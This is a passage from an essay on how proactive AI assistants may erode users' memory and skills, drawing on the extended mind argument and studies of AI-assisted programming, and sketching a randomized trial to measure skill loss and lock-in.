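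Refusing help can also do harm. An older person who avoids reminders in order to exercise their memory may miss medication they would have taken with an alarm. But giving up some abilities, such as memorizing phone numbers, may do very little harm.

In "The Extended Mind" (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made a more radical argument. They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, just as another person would recall it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, so its contents count among his beliefs. On this view, someone who relies on a good assistant has moved part of their memory to the assistant rather than lost it.

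Not every aid qualifies as part of a person's mind. Otto's notebook does because he always has it with him, can consult it easily, and trusts what it says without checking. He also put the information there himself because he had accepted it as true, although Clark and Chalmers were less sure that this last condition was necessary. A proactive assistant on a phone meets the first two conditions fairly well. It does worse on the last because software wrote many of its notes, which the user may never have read. Meeting the trust condition is also risky because the assistant makes mistakes, whereas Otto can sensibly rely on notes he wrote himself.

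The argument also implies that if an assistant's memory is part of its user's mind, a company that deletes it or won't let the user take it elsewhere does something much worse than cancel a subscription.

### When relying on the aid is reasonable

Losing an ability matters more when the aid that replaces it is not reliably available, when the ability is worth having for its own sake, or when the user needs the ability to supervise the aid.

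| What the user stops doing | Is the aid there when needed? | Is the ability valuable in itself? | Does the user need it to check the aid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorizing phone numbers | Nearly always | Hardly | No |
| Remembering appointments | Usually | To some people | A little, to notice when one is missing |
| Spotting which messages matter | Usually | Somewhat | Yes |
| Writing to a friend in trouble | Usually | Yes | Yes |

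Users can lose access to an assistant if its provider ends the service or raises the price, and a working assistant can fail to give a needed reminder. An outage that everyone knows about is less serious, because people can start making lists again. A missed reminder is harder to deal with, since Dupre and Ball's results suggest that people who fully trust a reminder stop keeping the plan in mind. If an assistant clearly showed what it isn't tracking, users would have a reason to remember those things themselves.

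Sharma and colleagues consider losing a skill disempowering if the person needs it to see the world accurately or to act on their own values. They don't consider it disempowering for someone who has GPS to forget how to navigate by the stars. Knowing what to say to a friend is much closer to the kind of skill a person needs for those purposes.

Some abilities are also worth having because others build on them. Liu and colleagues point out that a calculator can do fractions, but a child who never learns them will struggle with algebra. So an assistant that manages a diary can be bad for a 20-year-old who has never run one, even if it is harmless for a 45-year-old who has run a busy one for decades.

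The defence of offloading is weakest when the assistant needs supervision. People often fail to check suggestions even when they could, and an assistant may also erode their ability to check. In Shen and Tamkin's study, programmers who used AI did worst on finding errors, the skill they would need to catch the AI's mistakes.

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, found something similar when 54 computer science students built a small game. Some prompted an agent that edited their code directly. The others had to write the code themselves, with a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The students with the agent built a more accurate first version but understood their own code much less well. When they had to extend it without the agent, they did little better than the others, despite starting from better code. Understanding was lowest among students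 who pasted in the task description or accepted edits automatically. The students had asked for this help, but a user who approves ready-made replies all day is in a similar position. After a few months, that user may not know what they have agreed to with a client, and so may not notice when the next draft contradicts it.

### A trial that would settle more of this

None of these studies followed users of a proactive assistant for a year and then tested what they could do without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why comparing existing data isn't enough. Students score much higher on assignments where they can use AI than on supervised exams without it, but assignments and exams also differ in format, timing and stakes. Researchers would need to choose at random who gets the assistant and then give everyone the same tests.

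A good trial could recruit people who don't yet use such an assistant and divide them into three groups. One would get a proactive assistant, another a reactive one with the same model and data, and the third an ordinary calendar with alarms. Before the trial, and every three months during it, everyone would spend a week without AI. During that week, they would remember small errands like the email in Silva and colleagues' study, pick out the important messages in an unfamiliar inbox, and write a few difficult replies, which judges would rate without knowing each writer's group.

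The trial would have to be large. If people with ordinary calendars remembered 40% of the errands unaided, detecting a rate of 35% in another group would take nearly 1,500 people per group if each person had one errand. If each had ten, several hundred people per group would probably be enough.

The researchers should announce some of the weeks without AI in advance and start others without notice, for tasks where a lapse does no harm. If people do badly only in the unannounced weeks, they had stopped memorizing particular plans but could still do so when necessary. If they also do badly in the announced weeks, they may be out of practice or may have lost the ability. To tell which, some of them should go without the assistant for two months at the end of the trial. If they recover within a few weeks, they were probably out of practice.

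*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) raises the question of whether weaker learning comes from using AI itself or from doing less independent work. The trial could address this by recording how much planning and writing people still do themselves. If those who continue to do some of it keep their skills, an assistant could deliberately leave a few tasks to its user.

The researchers should also measure performance with the assistant, because a large reduction in missed appointments may outweigh a small loss of unaided memory. To study attachment, they could track how often people see friends and how distressed they feel during the weeks without AI. To study lock-in, they could end the trial by offering everyone with an assistant a better one for free, and offering a random half the transfer of all their stored history. If far more people in that half switched, the prospect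 of losing their history had kept others from switching.
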